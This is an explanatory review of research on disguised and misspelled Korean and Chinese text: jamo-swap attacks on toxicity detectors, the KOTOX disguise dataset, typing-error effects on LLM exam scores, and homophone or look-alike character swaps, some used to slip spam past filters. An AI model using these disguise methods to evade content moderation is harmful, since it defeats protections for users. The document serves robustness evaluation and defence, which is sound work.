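| Dataset | Detector | Unaltered | 10%, one jamo | 20%, one jamo | 30%, one jamo | 10%, two jamo | 20%, two jamo | 30%, two jamo |
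|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-HATERS | BERT | 73.8 | 73.6 | 71.9 | 69.5 | 73.1 | 69.6 | 66.3 |
| K-HATERS | RoBERTa | 65.0 | 63.5 | 58.2 | 52.4 | 58.2 | 44.9 | 31.5 |
| K-HATERS | KCBERT | 76.2 | 75.7 | 74.8 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 72.5 | 70.6 |
| KoLD | BERT | 75.1 | 74.6 | 70.6 | 66.4 | 73.5 | 67.2 | 56.6 |
| KoLD | RoBERTa | 72.6 | 71.6 | 66.6 | 60.8 | 69.7 | 56.5 | 41.6 |
| KoLD | KCBERT | 77.5 | 76.7 | 75.4 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 74.0 | 69.2 |

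Changing one jamo in 10 per cent of the syllables lowered scores by at most 1.5 points. At 30 per cent the drop was 2.8 to 12.6 points, and with two jamo changed per syllable it was 5.6 to 33.5 points.

If half the comments are offensive, a detector that flags every comment has a precision of 50 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5, or 66.7 per cent. Assuming that the scores refer to the offensive class, RoBERTa was below this level on K-HATERS even before the attack. The largest fall in the table, from 65.0 to 31.5, was therefore in a detector that was not much use to begin with. RoBERTa started from a respectable 72.6 on KoLD, but the ten runs behind its score of 41.6 under attack varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13.6 points.

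Kim and colleagues suspect that much of the damage comes from "unknown" tokens, which remove a word's content before it reaches the model. On K-HATERS, one-jamo swaps at 30 per cent raised the average share of unknown tokens from 0.4 to 17.9 per cent for BERT, but only from 0.5 to 4.7 per cent for KCBERT. Two-jamo swaps at the same rate raised KCBERT's share to 18.5 per cent. KCBERT then lost 5.6 points, close to the 4.3 points BERT lost at a similar share. On KoLD, the same comparison gives losses of 8.3 points for KCBERT and 8.7 for BERT. KCBERT's advantage seems to come largely from a vocabulary that covers more of the altered syllables, perhaps because people who write comments already use such spellings.

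Unknown tokens cannot explain RoBERTa's results, however. It had the same shares of unknown tokens as BERT, but its performance on K-HATERS fell nearly three times as much from one-jamo swaps at 30 per cent. RoBERTa may have learned the task less reliably, since its results also varied more between runs on unaltered text.

These figures don't measure the worst case, because PHISH picks positions and replacements at random and never queries the detector. The table of substitutes allows only about 30 one-jamo variants of 감기에 걸렸어요, so someone with access to the detector could try them all and keep the most harmful one. Kim and colleagues did not run such a search. The rest of their paper covers MESH, a defence that gives the detector the text's pronunciation as well as its spelling.

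### Disguises from real posts

PHISH uses only complete Korean syllables. Earlier researchers whom Kim and colleagues cite also broke syllables into exposed jamo, to test a defence called layer pooling, and internet users have many more tricks. The dataset of Lee and colleagues, KOTOX, covers a wider range of them with 17 rules in five classes:

| Class | Rules | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
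| Sound | 8 | Letters, with the pronunciation roughly preserved | 들어봐 ("listen") → 드러봐 |
| Appearance | 3 | Characters, for others that look similar | 멍멍이 ("doggy") → 댕댕이 |
| Transliteration | 3 | The script or the language | 망했어요 ("I blew it") → mang했어요 |
| Order and spacing | 2 | The sequence of syllables or the gaps between words | 외국여행 ("trip abroad") → 외여국행 |
| Added symbols | 1 | Nothing in the words themselves | hearts or brackets around a word |

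The sound rules include swaps like those in PHISH but also insert letters. For example, 안에 ("inside") becomes 안네, which repeats the ㄴ that a speaker already carries over to the second syllable. Lee and colleagues left out deletions because they remove too much information for the reader.

In the transliteration class, one rule replaces a syllable with a Chinese character that has the same Korean pronunciation. The first syllable of 수상해 ("suspicious") becomes 水 ("water"), which Koreans read as *su*. Another rule translates a word and writes the foreign word in Hangul, so 해산물 ("seafood") becomes 씨푸드 (*ssipudeu*). No fixed table could cover these translations, so Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, write them and the disguises in Latin letters. Some of the disguises in KOTOX therefore reflect what a language model tends to produce, although human readers later tested samples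 of the dataset.

*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), which tests whether models can restore scrambled expressions, notes that a Korean syllable on its own usually gives a weaker clue to meaning than a Chinese character does. A reader of scrambled Korean therefore has mostly sounds to go on, while a reader of scrambled Chinese still sees several meaningful characters.

### How a dog becomes a 댕댕이

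멍멍이 (*meongmeongi*) is a childlike word for a dog, from 멍멍, the Korean "woof woof". The disguised form 댕댕이 (*daengdaengi*) looks much like it but sounds quite different. In 머, the box ㅁ is to the left of ㅓ. In 대, the letter ㄷ is open on the right, but the first upright stroke of ㅐ closes it into a box. The rest of ㅐ, a short bar and a second upright, then looks like ㅓ. Adding ㅇ underneath gives 멍 and 댕.

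Koreans call this kind of wordplay Yaminjeongeum. The name combines Hunminjeongeum, the original name of the Korean alphabet, with a nickname for the baseball forum of the website DC Inside. There are no official rules, but some swaps are popular, such as 귀 for 커 and 명 for 띵. People also rotate words. 눈물 ("tears") becomes 롬곡 when turned upside down, and 비버 ("beaver") becomes 뜨또 after a quarter turn. People mostly do this for fun, not to evade filters. By 2018, 댕댕이 had become so common that an insurance company used it in an advertisement.

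These swaps differ from sound-based ones in two ways that matter for software. First, 멍 and 댕 differ in both the initial consonant and the vowel, so an attack that changes one jamo per syllable will never turn one into the other. Second, knowing the pronunciation doesn't help to recover the original word, because only the shape is similar. A model can learn the word 댕댕이 from the many texts that contain it, but that won't help when the same swap is applied to a word nobody has disguised this way before.

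Writers can substitute similar-looking characters from other scripts into Korean text by breaking up a syllable block or replacing it entirely. One example in KOTOX turns 야구 ("baseball") into OF구, with O for ㅇ and F for ㅑ. Kim and colleagues argue that visual substitution does not apply to Korean, because Unicode provides no way to replace a jamo with a similar-looking character from another script, but that is true only inside a syllable block such as 감, which cannot contain a Latin letter. Kim and Kim, in *Preprocessing technique for natural language processing considering the form of characters*, report that abusive comments contain non-Korean characters and that models become less accurate as the number of these characters grows.

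### From rules to a dataset

Lee and colleagues started from K/DA, a collection of 7,555 sentence pairs. Each pair has a neutral sentence and a toxic version that a language model wrote in the style of online communities. Three native speakers checked every pair and rejected those with problems such as an offensive "neutral" sentence, garbled text or real names. All three accepted 5,160 pairs. Removing very short sentences and keeping only one toxic version of each neutral sentence left 2,294 pairs.

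They disguised each pair three times, with two, three and four rules, which produced 6,882 disguised pairs. They applied each rule to 30 or 50 per cent of the tokens in a sentence where possible. The resulting texts are heavily altered, with about eight changed stretches on average. For example, 언니 언제 엄마 밥 먹었었어?, roughly "when did you eat Mum's cooking?", became 언 니 얺 제 엄마 밥 먹겆엊어? after three rules.

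KOTOX applies the same disguising rules to the offensive and inoffensive sentences in each pair, so a detector cannot use the disguise itself as a sign of toxicity. The dataset therefore does not reflect sites where almost all disguised comments come from abusive users. Odd spelling alone could help a filter detect abuse there, though the filter would also flag people who write that way for fun.

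### Detecting disguised toxicity

Lee and colleagues tested three existing toxicity detectors. HateBERT is an English model trained on Reddit posts. The other two, offensiveRoBERTa and a larger one they call XLM-R, build on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model. The researchers trained each detector further on ordinary Korean sentences from the dataset, on disguised ones, or on both, and calculated F1 for the toxic class.

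| Detector | Training text | F1 on ordinary text | F1 on disguised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | ordinary | 95.06 | 53.66 |
| XLM-R | disguised | 96.30 | 89.57 |
| XLM-R | both | 96.16 | 88.13 |
| offensiveRoBERTa | ordinary | 91.86 | 69.98 |
| offensiveRoBERTa | disguised | 92.02 | 84.97 |
| offensiveRoBERTa | both | 92.68 | 86.94 |
| HateBERT | ordinary | 76.69 | 65.88 |
| HateBERT | disguised | 77.19 | 71.65 |
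| HateBERT | both | 78.44 | 71.32 |

The most striking result is XLM-R's fall from 95.06 to 53.66, but this 41-point drop is not a dependable average. Lee and colleagues ran each experiment three times and report standard deviations of 47.56 and 27.19 points for these two scores. Three scores that average 95.06 and cannot exceed 100 can have a standard deviation of at most 9. One run may have failed completely and been left out of the published score, or the table may contain an error.

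The results for the other two detectors are firmer evidence because they varied much less between runs. Disguising the sentences lowered F1 by 22 points for offensiveRoBERTa and 11 for HateBERT. Half the test sentences are toxic, so flagging every sentence would again give an F1 of 66.7. After training on ordinary text, offensiveRoBERTa scored only slightly above that on disguised sentences, and HateBERT scored slightly below it.

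Training on disguised text restored most of the performance that the two multilingual models had lost, without lowering their scores on ordinary text. XLM-R reached 89.57, this time with a standard deviation of only 0.11. The training and test sentences were disguised using the same 17 rules, so the result shows that a detector can learn these disguises, but it doesn't show how the detector would handle others. KOTOX doesn't test detectors on a class of disguise missing from their training.

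Applying more rules made detection harder. HateBERT, trained on ordinary text, scored 76.7 on ordinary sentences, 69.9 after two rules, 64.5 after three and 63.0 after four, so the first two rules caused about half of the loss.

Results from a different detection task suggest that even light damage to text can defeat a detector. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) examines detectors that distinguish essays by language models from essays by people. XLM-RoBERTa trained for this task did very well on clean text, and on essays it beat the paper's own method. The researchers then inserted typing errors, including jamo swaps and spacing mistakes, into the machine-written essays only. XLM-RoBERTa's performance fell almost to chance once the error rate passed 3 per cent, whereas PHISH at 10 per cent hardly affected the toxicity detectors.

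Detecting toxicity differs from detecting machine-written text. An offensive comment often contains several words that mark it as offensive, while human and machine writing differ in small regularities of style, which typing errors disturb. The errors may also have made the machine-written essays look more human, since people make typing mistakes and language models rarely do. The result is a reason not to assume that one error rate is safe for all Korean detectors, but it doesn't show that the threshold for toxicity detectors is 3 per cent.

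### Which disguises work best?

Lee and colleagues also measured how often HateBERT mislabelled sentences from each class of disguise. The error rate was 27 per cent for sound, 29 per cent for both appearance and transliteration, 35 per cent for order and spacing, and 36 per cent for added symbols. They conclude that current language models are more vulnerable to changes in structure and to added symbols than to altered letters.

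HateBERT had already been trained on KOTOX, so the figures measure which disguises remain difficult after training and do not support such a general conclusion. A detector that had not been trained on KOTOX might rank the disguises differently. HateBERT also saw more examples of sound rules than of added symbols, because sound rules can apply almost anywhere and are the most common in the dataset.

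The rules are also hard to assess separately because every sentence contains at least two. If a sentence with both a vowel swap and inserted hearts is mislabelled, it counts as an error for each rule. Lee and colleagues looked for links between rules in the sentences with only two, found no strong correlations and concluded that the rules act independently. That reduces the concern about mixing but doesn't address the effect of training. The figures also come from a single model built for English, and the two multilingual models handled disguised Korean much better.

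A better test would disguise the same sentences with one rule at a time and give them to a detector trained only on ordinary text. Without that test, the error rates show that every class of disguise can fool a trained HateBERT, but they show little about which class would work best against another detector.

### Can people and language models read the originals?

To check that people can still understand the disguised text, Lee and colleagues asked three native speakers to restore 500 sentences to standard Korean. They compared the results with the originals using chrF, which measures how many short character sequences two texts share on a scale from 0 to 100. The three speakers' restorations scored 82.9, 82.9 and 80.6. A perfect score is unrealistic because it would require the same spacing and wording as the original.

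The readers were probably better than most people at recovering the original text. The native speakers listed in the paper as evaluators with no training in Korean linguistics were all doctoral students in computer science or artificial intelligence, with 10 to 13 years of experience in online communities. An older reader who has never seen Yaminjeongeum might recover much less.

The researchers gave the same task to four language models, using disguised versions of the neutral sentences. They tried it first with instructions alone and then with five worked examples. They also trained the three open models, which anyone can download, on KOTOX. The table shows chrF scores:

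| Model | Instructions only | Five examples | After training on KOTOX |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 41.8 | 52.6 | not trained |
| Bllossom | 14.1 | 21.1 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 19.4 | 36.3 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 7.6 | 14.4 | 34.4 |

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, did better without any examples than the open models did after training, but even with five examples it scored about 30 points below the human readers. The Korean models EXAONE and Bllossom had no clear advantage over Qwen2.5. Scoring by characters somewhat exaggerates the gap between models and human readers, because correct paraphrases lose points. On BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, the readers averaged 95.6 and the trained Qwen2.5 reached 77.9.

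When the trained models failed, they usually wrote fluent Korean with a different meaning. Only 1 per cent of outputs still contained strange characters. Given a disguised form of 검진 ("medical check-up"), a model wrote 그친 ("stopped"). It restored 매운 맛 ("spicy taste") as 맛있는 ("delicious") and replaced 씨푸드 ("seafood") with 소고기 ("beef"). A moderator who sees only the restored text would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

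Some rules were easier to undo than others. The trained Qwen2.5 scored 52.7 on sentences with an inserted initial consonant and 48.9 on those with altered spacing, both of which keep all the original letters. It scored 34.6 when characters from other scripts replaced parts of syllables and 34.9 when simple vowels became compound ones. A compound vowel can often correspond to several originals, so the model has to infer the right one from context. Like HateBERT's error rates, these averages don't isolate the effect of a single rule, because each sentence also contains others.

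Restoring disguised text can work against a moderator who wants harmless text, because it can make the output more toxic. In another task, the models had to rewrite disguised toxic sentences as neutral ones. Giving them five worked examples brought their outputs closer to the neutral reference sentences, but also raised the outputs' toxicity scores on Google's Perspective API, an automatic rating service. Qwen2.5's score rose from 9.9 to 11.5. The examples had helped the models read the disguised text but not remove the insults. Training on KOTOX reduced Qwen2.5's score to 4.4, but 80 per cent of its outputs were still closer to the toxic original than to the neutral version.

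### Real reviews and newer models

To check whether their rules resemble real disguises, Lee and colleagues collected 144 disguised reviews from some of the sites they had based the rules on. Reviewers often disguise their text for reasons other than evading moderators. One example in the paper contains the phrase 한국인들만 알아볼 수, from a sentence about something only Koreans can understand, which suggests that some travellers want to warn each other without the host being able to translate the review with software.

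Training on KOTOX also helped with these reviews. It raised the chrF score from 11.4 to 22.0 for Qwen2.5, from 5.8 to 29.4 for EXAONE and from 15.8 to 30.6 for Bllossom. All three still scored lower than on KOTOX itself, by 14, 5 and 9 points respectively. For Qwen2.5 the gap is more than a third of its KOTOX score, though Lee and colleagues describe the difference as slight. The rules seem to capture part of what people do on these sites. It is less certain that they also match the disguises in abusive comments, because the test on these reviews measured restoration, not toxicity detection.

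The language models in these experiments are now old, and Lee and colleagues avoided the newer Qwen and EXAONE models, which reason at length before answering, because their outputs were too wordy. That choice may have excluded the models best suited to the task. VoiceTube's *Korean Cipher with OpenAI o1* (2024) reproduces a demonstration in which o1-preview, an early reasoning model, translated a badly garbled Korean sentence to the presenter's satisfaction. A single sentence chosen by the developer is weak evidence, but the demonstration predates GPT-4.1, which has the highest scores of any model tested on KOTOX. Nobody appears to have published KOTOX results for a model released in 2026, so we can infer little from the 30-point gap between GPT-4.1 and the human readers about how well current models read disguised Korean.

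## How much do large language models lose on Korean typing errors?

Ordinary typing mistakes damage Korean text in much the same way as deliberate disguises. In *Handling Out-Of-Vocabulary Problem in Hangeul Word Embeddings*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) put errors into 40 per cent of the words in Korean film reviews, and the accuracy of a classifier using an older jamo-based method fell from 68.8 to 62.3 per cent. Lee and Lee (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on large language models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*. They put five kinds of typing error into exam questions and measured how many more questions the models got wrong.

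### Typing one letter at a time

The standard Korean keyboard has consonants on the left and vowels on the right, and each key enters one jamo, or letter. Input software assembles the letters into syllable blocks as the user types. Someone typing 감기 presses ㄱ, ㅏ, ㅁ, ㄱ and ㅣ. After each of the first three keys, the screen shows ㄱ, then 가, then 감. The second ㄱ starts a new block, which ㅣ completes as 기.

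A mistake therefore usually affects a letter inside a block. The table applies the five errors to the start of 감기가 다 낫다니 다행이야, which roughly means "I'm glad you're over your cold".

| Error | Change | Result | Are the syllables still valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | A letter from a neighbouring key replaces the right one | 검기가 다 | Usually |
| Lost final | The final consonant disappears | 가기가 다 | Always |
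| Repetition | A second copy of a letter appears beside the block | ㄱ감기가 다 | Yes, but with an exposed jamo |
| Transposition | The letters of a block change places | ㄱㅁㅏ기가 다 | No, the block becomes exposed jamo |
| Lost space | Two words run together | 감기가다 | Always |

When Lee and Lee substitute a letter, they choose the replacement from at most the two nearest keys. The key for ㅏ lies between those for ㅓ and ㅣ, so 감 can become 검 or 김. PHISH, a sound-based attack, makes neither change.

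The transpositions distort the text more than real typing errors would. Someone typing 감기가 who pressed ㅁ before ㅏ would see ㄱ마기가, because the input software joins a consonant to the vowel after it. Lee and Lee's program leaves all three letters of the syllable separate. In one test question it turns 있는 into ㅇㅆㅣㄴㄴㅡ, but the same key presses on a real keyboard would give ㅇ씬느. The paper's appendix says the program swaps the initial and final consonants, but the printed examples swap the vowel and the final consonant.

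### Exam questions with errors

The questions come from KMMLU, a collection of 35,030 four-choice questions from Korean exams in 45 subjects. For each type of error, Lee and Lee altered 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 per cent of the syllables in each question, chosen at random, or the same percentages of the spaces when the error was a lost space. They used only one type of error in each version and left the answer choices unchanged. This gave 25 altered versions of each question, or 875,750 in all.

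The program rounds the number of errors down, but every version contains at least one. The question 유형자산의 원가를 구성하는 것은? ("What makes up the cost of tangible assets?") has 14 syllables and three spaces. One syllable changes at the 5 per cent rate and three at the 25 per cent rate, but the question loses one space at every rate.

Lee and Lee tested four models with 2.4 to 7.8 billion parameters. Two were versions of LG's Korean-English model EXAONE 3.5, one was SK Telecom's A.X 3.1 Light, trained mainly for Korean, and one was Alibaba's multilingual Qwen3. The models had to give the letter of the answer at once, without any working. The table shows their accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five rates:

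| Model | No errors | Substitution | Lost final | Repetition | Transposition | Lost space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 2.4B | 41.9 | 39.1 | 38.9 | 40.6 | 38.4 | 41.7 |
| EXAONE 7.8B | 47.2 | 43.7 | 43.3 | 45.3 | 41.4 | 46.9 |
| A.X Light | 49.5 | 46.2 | 45.6 | 48.5 | 46.2 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.5 | 46.8 | 46.3 | 49.2 | 46.4 | 50.4 |

Accuracy fell steadily as the rate rose. At 25 per cent, EXAONE 7.8B lost up to 10.0 points and Qwen3 up to 7.0.

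These losses look small partly because a model that guesses gets a quarter of the questions right. EXAONE 7.8B scored 47.2 per cent on clean questions, which is 22.2 points above chance. With transposed letters it scored 41.4 per cent, a loss of 5.8 points, or about a quarter of its margin over chance. A fall of 10.0 points removes 45 per cent of that margin.

The figures may still understate how much meaning was lost, because the intact answer choices contain clues. One question asks which of four devices does not put data into a computer: a keyboard, an optical mouse, a digitiser or a plotter. A model could pick the plotter as the only output device without reading the question, though Qwen3 got this one wrong.

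Whether a typing error leaves a stray jamo (a letter outside a syllable block) does not reliably predict how much scores fall. Repeating a letter leaves a stray jamo but lowered scores by only 1.0 to 1.9 points, while dropping a final consonant leaves only valid syllables and lowered them by 3.0 to 4.2. This is probably because repetition keeps the original syllable and adds a letter, whereas dropping a final consonant removes information and can produce a different word. Transposition keeps every letter but breaks up the syllable block, so the tokeniser can no longer use its token for that syllable.

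Removing spaces lowers scores by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. Lee and Lee suggest that tokenisers partly recover the word boundaries, but they did not test this. Koreans also often leave out spaces, so the models will have seen plenty of such text in training. A Korean word has about three syllables, so the test removes fewer spaces than it alters syllables, but even three times the measured loss would be under one point.

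The random choice of syllables had little effect. Lee and Lee generated the whole benchmark two more times with different random choices, and no model's average accuracy moved by more than 0.07 points. The largest difference in any single condition was 0.57 points. Errors in the exam questions could also affect the results. *From KMMLU-Redux to Pro* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced a smaller version of KMMLU with critical errors removed. Faulty questions lower the scores on clean and altered text alike, so they are more likely to hide part of the loss than to create it.

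### How realistic are the errors?

Lee and Lee compared their five types with 729,755 errors that Korean users made when typing or dictating, taken from the public data site AI-Hub. The types covered 96.2 per cent of all errors and 99.1 per cent of those made on a keyboard. Among the keyboard errors, 43.5 per cent involved a lost space, 39.5 per cent a substitution, 19.6 per cent a lost final, 12.9 per cent a repetition and 3.9 per cent a transposition. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one error can belong to several types.

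The most common type of error therefore did almost no harm, and EXAONE 7.8B lost the most points on the rarest type. It lost an average of 3.1 points across the five types, or about 2.3 when the types are weighted by their share of real keyboard errors.

The comparison supports the choice of error types, but it doesn't show how often people make mistakes. Random errors in 5 per cent of syllables affect about 14 per cent of three-syllable words, and errors in 25 per cent affect about 58 per cent. In a collection of texts by learners of Korean, Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* list only 4 per cent of words as containing typing errors. Hurried chat messages may contain more, but even the lowest rate in the test is probably high for ordinary writing. Losses at the lowest rate are smaller than the averages in the table.

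It is also unclear how well people would do on the altered questions, because Lee and Lee did not ask anyone to answer them. Kwon and colleagues argue that English readers easily recognise "englihs", while Korean errors can be hard even for native speakers because a misplaced letter breaks up the syllable block, but they give only examples, not measurements. Some of the models' losses may therefore come from text that nobody could read reliably.

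### Do the models register the errors?

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers called its hidden state. Lee and Lee examined the hidden state of the last token in the input to see whether typing errors change it in a recognisable way. They used 176 general-knowledge questions from another Korean benchmark, HAERAE Bench, and kept KMMLU for testing.

To choose a layer, they calculated a Fisher separation score for each one:

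J = ‖μ_typo − μ_clean‖² ÷ (tr Σ_clean + tr Σ_typo)

μ_typo and μ_clean are the average hidden states for questions with and without errors, so the numerator is the squared distance between the two averages. The denominator adds the two groups' total variances, which measure how widely each group's hidden states scatter around their average. If the averages are 2 units apart and each group has a total variance of 10, J is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2.

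The score peaked at layer 9 or 10 in three of the models and at layer 18 in Qwen3. Averaged over the four models, it was 0.164 for transposition, 0.078 for repetition, 0.058 for substitution and 0.052 for lost final consonants. It was 0.009 for lost spaces, which fits their small effect on accuracy.

Lee and Lee tested whether a shift in the hidden state simply means that the model is about to answer wrongly. They compared two directions, both starting from the average hidden state for clean questions that a model answered correctly. One leads to the average for clean questions it answered wrongly, and the other to the average for questions with typing errors. They plotted each question along the wrong-answer direction and along the part of the typo direction at right angles to it. Questions with typing errors had shifted along this second axis whether or not the model answered them correctly.

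The plot is only modest evidence, because its axis points towards the average question with errors and so separates the two groups to some extent by construction. A test with new questions is more convincing. Lee and Lee used a linear probe, a simple classifier that converts a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state into a probability. They trained it to distinguish clean questions from questions with three of the four types of jamo error, then tested whether it could detect the fourth type in KMMLU.

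They measured the probe's success by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen question with errors a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average over the four unseen error types ranged from 0.905 for Qwen3 to 0.943 for A.X Light. Transposition was the easiest type to detect, at 0.971 or more, and lost finals were the hardest, at 0.843 to 0.922. Even when only 5 per cent of syllables contained errors, the averages were 0.79 to 0.85.

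Lee and Lee take the results at 5 per cent as evidence that the probe detects the errors and not just sentences that no longer make sense. They do not compare the probe with a simple count of exposed jamo or rare tokens, which might catch most transpositions and repetitions. Such a count would work less well for lost finals, where every syllable is valid, so the probe's success on those is the most informative. The models' hidden states evidently contain information about the errors, but the models still lose accuracy. Lee and Lee use the probe to decide when a model should reason step by step.

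### Mathematics problems

Lee and Lee repeated the accuracy test on HRM8K, a set of 8,011 mathematics problems in Korean. The models had to write the answer themselves, so guessing contributes much less than on KMMLU. The errors affected only Korean syllables and spaces, which left the digits intact. The table again shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five rates:

| Model | No errors | Substitution | Lost final | Repetition | Transposition | Lost space |
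|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 2.4B | 31.5 | 25.6 | 24.9 | 29.0 | 24.2 | 30.7 |
| EXAONE 7.8B | 37.7 | 32.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 | 30.6 | 37.2 |
| A.X Light | 40.4 | 36.4 | 35.7 | 39.9 | 36.6 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.0 | 26.6 | 26.5 | 31.7 | 27.3 | 34.0 |

As on KMMLU, missing spaces and repetition did little harm, and the other three errors did much more. Qwen3 lost 7.5 of its 34.0 points when final consonants were dropped, more than a fifth of its correct answers. A.X Light was the least affected, losing at most 4.7 points.

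### Do larger models lose less?

Lee and Lee conclude that a larger model is not more robust to errors inside syllables. Their main evidence is that transposition on KMMLU hurt EXAONE 7.8B more than EXAONE 2.4B. These two are the only models in the main experiment that differ mostly in size, since Qwen3 and A.X Light also differ from them in training data and vocabulary.

Even for this pair, the results are mixed. On KMMLU, transposition removed 26 per cent of the larger model's margin above chance and 21 per cent of the smaller one's, while substitutions and lost finals removed almost equal shares from both. On HRM8K, the larger model lost a smaller share of its score with all three types of error, for example 19 per cent with transposition, compared with 23 per cent for the smaller model.

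Lee and Lee also ran the KMMLU test on two much larger models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters. Jamo errors again reduced accuracy more than missing spaces did, so large models are still vulnerable, but the paper graphs the losses without giving figures. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that, in other languages, larger models mostly lost a smaller share of their score.

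An experiment with speech recognition errors, rather than typing errors, gives better evidence on size in Korean. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) had a synthetic voice read out 1,500 questions, added background noise and ran the recordings through a speech recogniser. They gave each transcript, along with an undamaged passage containing the answer, to four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and scored each response by its overlap with the correct answer.

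When the recogniser got about 11 per cent of the characters wrong, Qwen2.5 7B kept 93 per cent of its score on the original questions and Qwen2.5 32B kept 94 per cent. At an error rate of 50 per cent, they kept 63 and 68 per cent. The larger model had only a slight advantage, though Jung and Choi ran it in a compressed form that may have lowered its accuracy.

Jung and Choi attribute the losses mainly to information missing from the transcript. In one example, the recogniser turned a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty into one about the "first dynasty". A model of any size then has to work out from the passage which dynasty the speaker meant. They found 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character, and in 87.6 per cent of them the error was in a content word rather than a grammatical particle. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.643 out of 1 on questions with content-word errors and 0.677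 on those with particle errors. It scored 0.819 on the full set of original questions, but that set also includes questions that the recogniser transcribed perfectly, which may be easier.

### Stronger models and step-by-step reasoning

The models in Lee and Lee's main experiment are small and answered without reasoning. When Lee and Lee let them reason step by step on KMMLU, their scores rose on both clean and damaged questions, but the gap remained. For three of the four models, transposition lowered scores by more points with reasoning than without. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, another recent test with damaged Korean, doesn't settle how much stronger models lose to typing errors, because it scrambles whole syllable blocks and leaves the letters inside them in place.

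*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-4o on 100 school mathematics problems in English. Step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy on clean problems from 42 to 90 per cent, but swapping letters in the problems lowered it to 70 per cent.

Puzzles offer some evidence of how well stronger models handle jamo. In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to split Korean syllables into jamo, transform them and put them back together. They adjusted the difficulty so that Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved about half the puzzles. GPT-5.5 solved 87.3 per cent, Gemini 3.1 57.3 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 47.0 per cent. Among the open Qwen3.5 models, larger ones did not always do better. The 9-billion-parameter version scored 12.3 per cent, the 27-billion version 1.3 per cent and the 397-billion version 46.3 per cent.

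Each puzzle combines several steps, so these scores are not comparable with those of Edman and colleagues, who tested splitting and assembling syllables as separate tasks, but they do help to locate the difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 74.3 per cent of cipher puzzles with English letters but only 5.7 per cent of those in Korean, which require a model to take syllables apart, shift the jamo and recombine them. In puzzles where jamo only stand for digits, it did slightly better in Korean than in English. GPT-5.5 solved 95.3 per cent of the English ciphers and 93.7 per cent of the Korean ones.

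No published test appears to have measured how Korean typing errors affect models as strong as GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's puzzle scores suggest it could undo many of Lee and Lee's transpositions, which keep every letter of the original word. Dropped final consonants may remain harder to restore, because the altered word doesn't contain them.

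## How do attacks on Chinese swap characters that look or sound alike?

Attackers usually disguise a Korean word by changing a letter inside a syllable block. Chinese characters have no letters, so attackers typically swap a whole character for one that looks or sounds similar, which lets readers recover the original. Typing mistakes look much the same. Most people type Chinese in pinyin, the official Latin spelling of Mandarin sounds, then pick the character from a list, and they can easily pick a wrong one that sounds identical.

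### Where the replacements come from

| Method | Original | Altered | What the reader has to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sound | 微信 ("WeChat") | 薇信 | 微 and 薇 are both *wēi* |
| Similar shape | 池塘 ("pond") | 也塘 | Only the water component 氵 is missing |
| Splitting | 树 ("tree") | 木又寸 | The three parts stand side by side |
| Another script | 加 ("add") | カロ | Two Japanese letters resemble the parts 力 and 口 |
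| Traditional form | 乐 ("happy") | 樂 | Taiwan and Hong Kong write the character this way |
| Full pinyin | 汉 (as in "Chinese character") | han | The sound, without its tone |
| Pinyin initials | 生日 ("birthday", *shēngrì*) | sr | The first letter of each syllable |

The example of replacing 微 with 薇 comes from *Enhance Robustness of Language Models Against Variation Attack through Graph Integration* (Xiong, Qing and colleagues, 2024), which describes spam that uses this swap to hide a request to add the sender on WeChat. Most of the other examples come from *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), which notes that initials are ambiguous, since "sr" also fits 杀人 (*shārén*), "to kill someone".

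Attackers can also chain several steps together. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (Huang and Chen, 2024) describes a program that translates 快 ("fast") into English and then spells out the sound of the English word in Chinese characters. The result is 发思特 (*fāsītè*), which a reader who knows no English would not understand.

### How software finds similar characters

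To find homophones, a program looks up each character's pinyin in a table and lists the other characters with the same spelling. Many attacks ignore tone, which leaves Mandarin with only about 400 different syllables, so a common character usually has plenty of homophones. Liu and colleagues, for example, replace 刺 (*cì*) in the word for "pungent" with 词 (*cí*), which means "word".

In *Phun-Bench*, Yue, Shen and Lu (2026) classify similarity in sound more finely, comparing two syllables by whether their initials, finals and tones each match. This gives eight types of similarity. For example, *gào* differs from *gāo* only in tone, *māo* only in its initial and *gē* only in its final.

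Pinyin tables can lead to the wrong substitution when a character has more than one pronunciation. 乐 is *lè* when it means "happy" and *yuè* when it means "music". If the program picks the wrong reading, the replacement doesn't sound like the original, and the model's mistake isn't evidence of a weakness, because a human reader would be confused too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this occasionally happened in their experiments.

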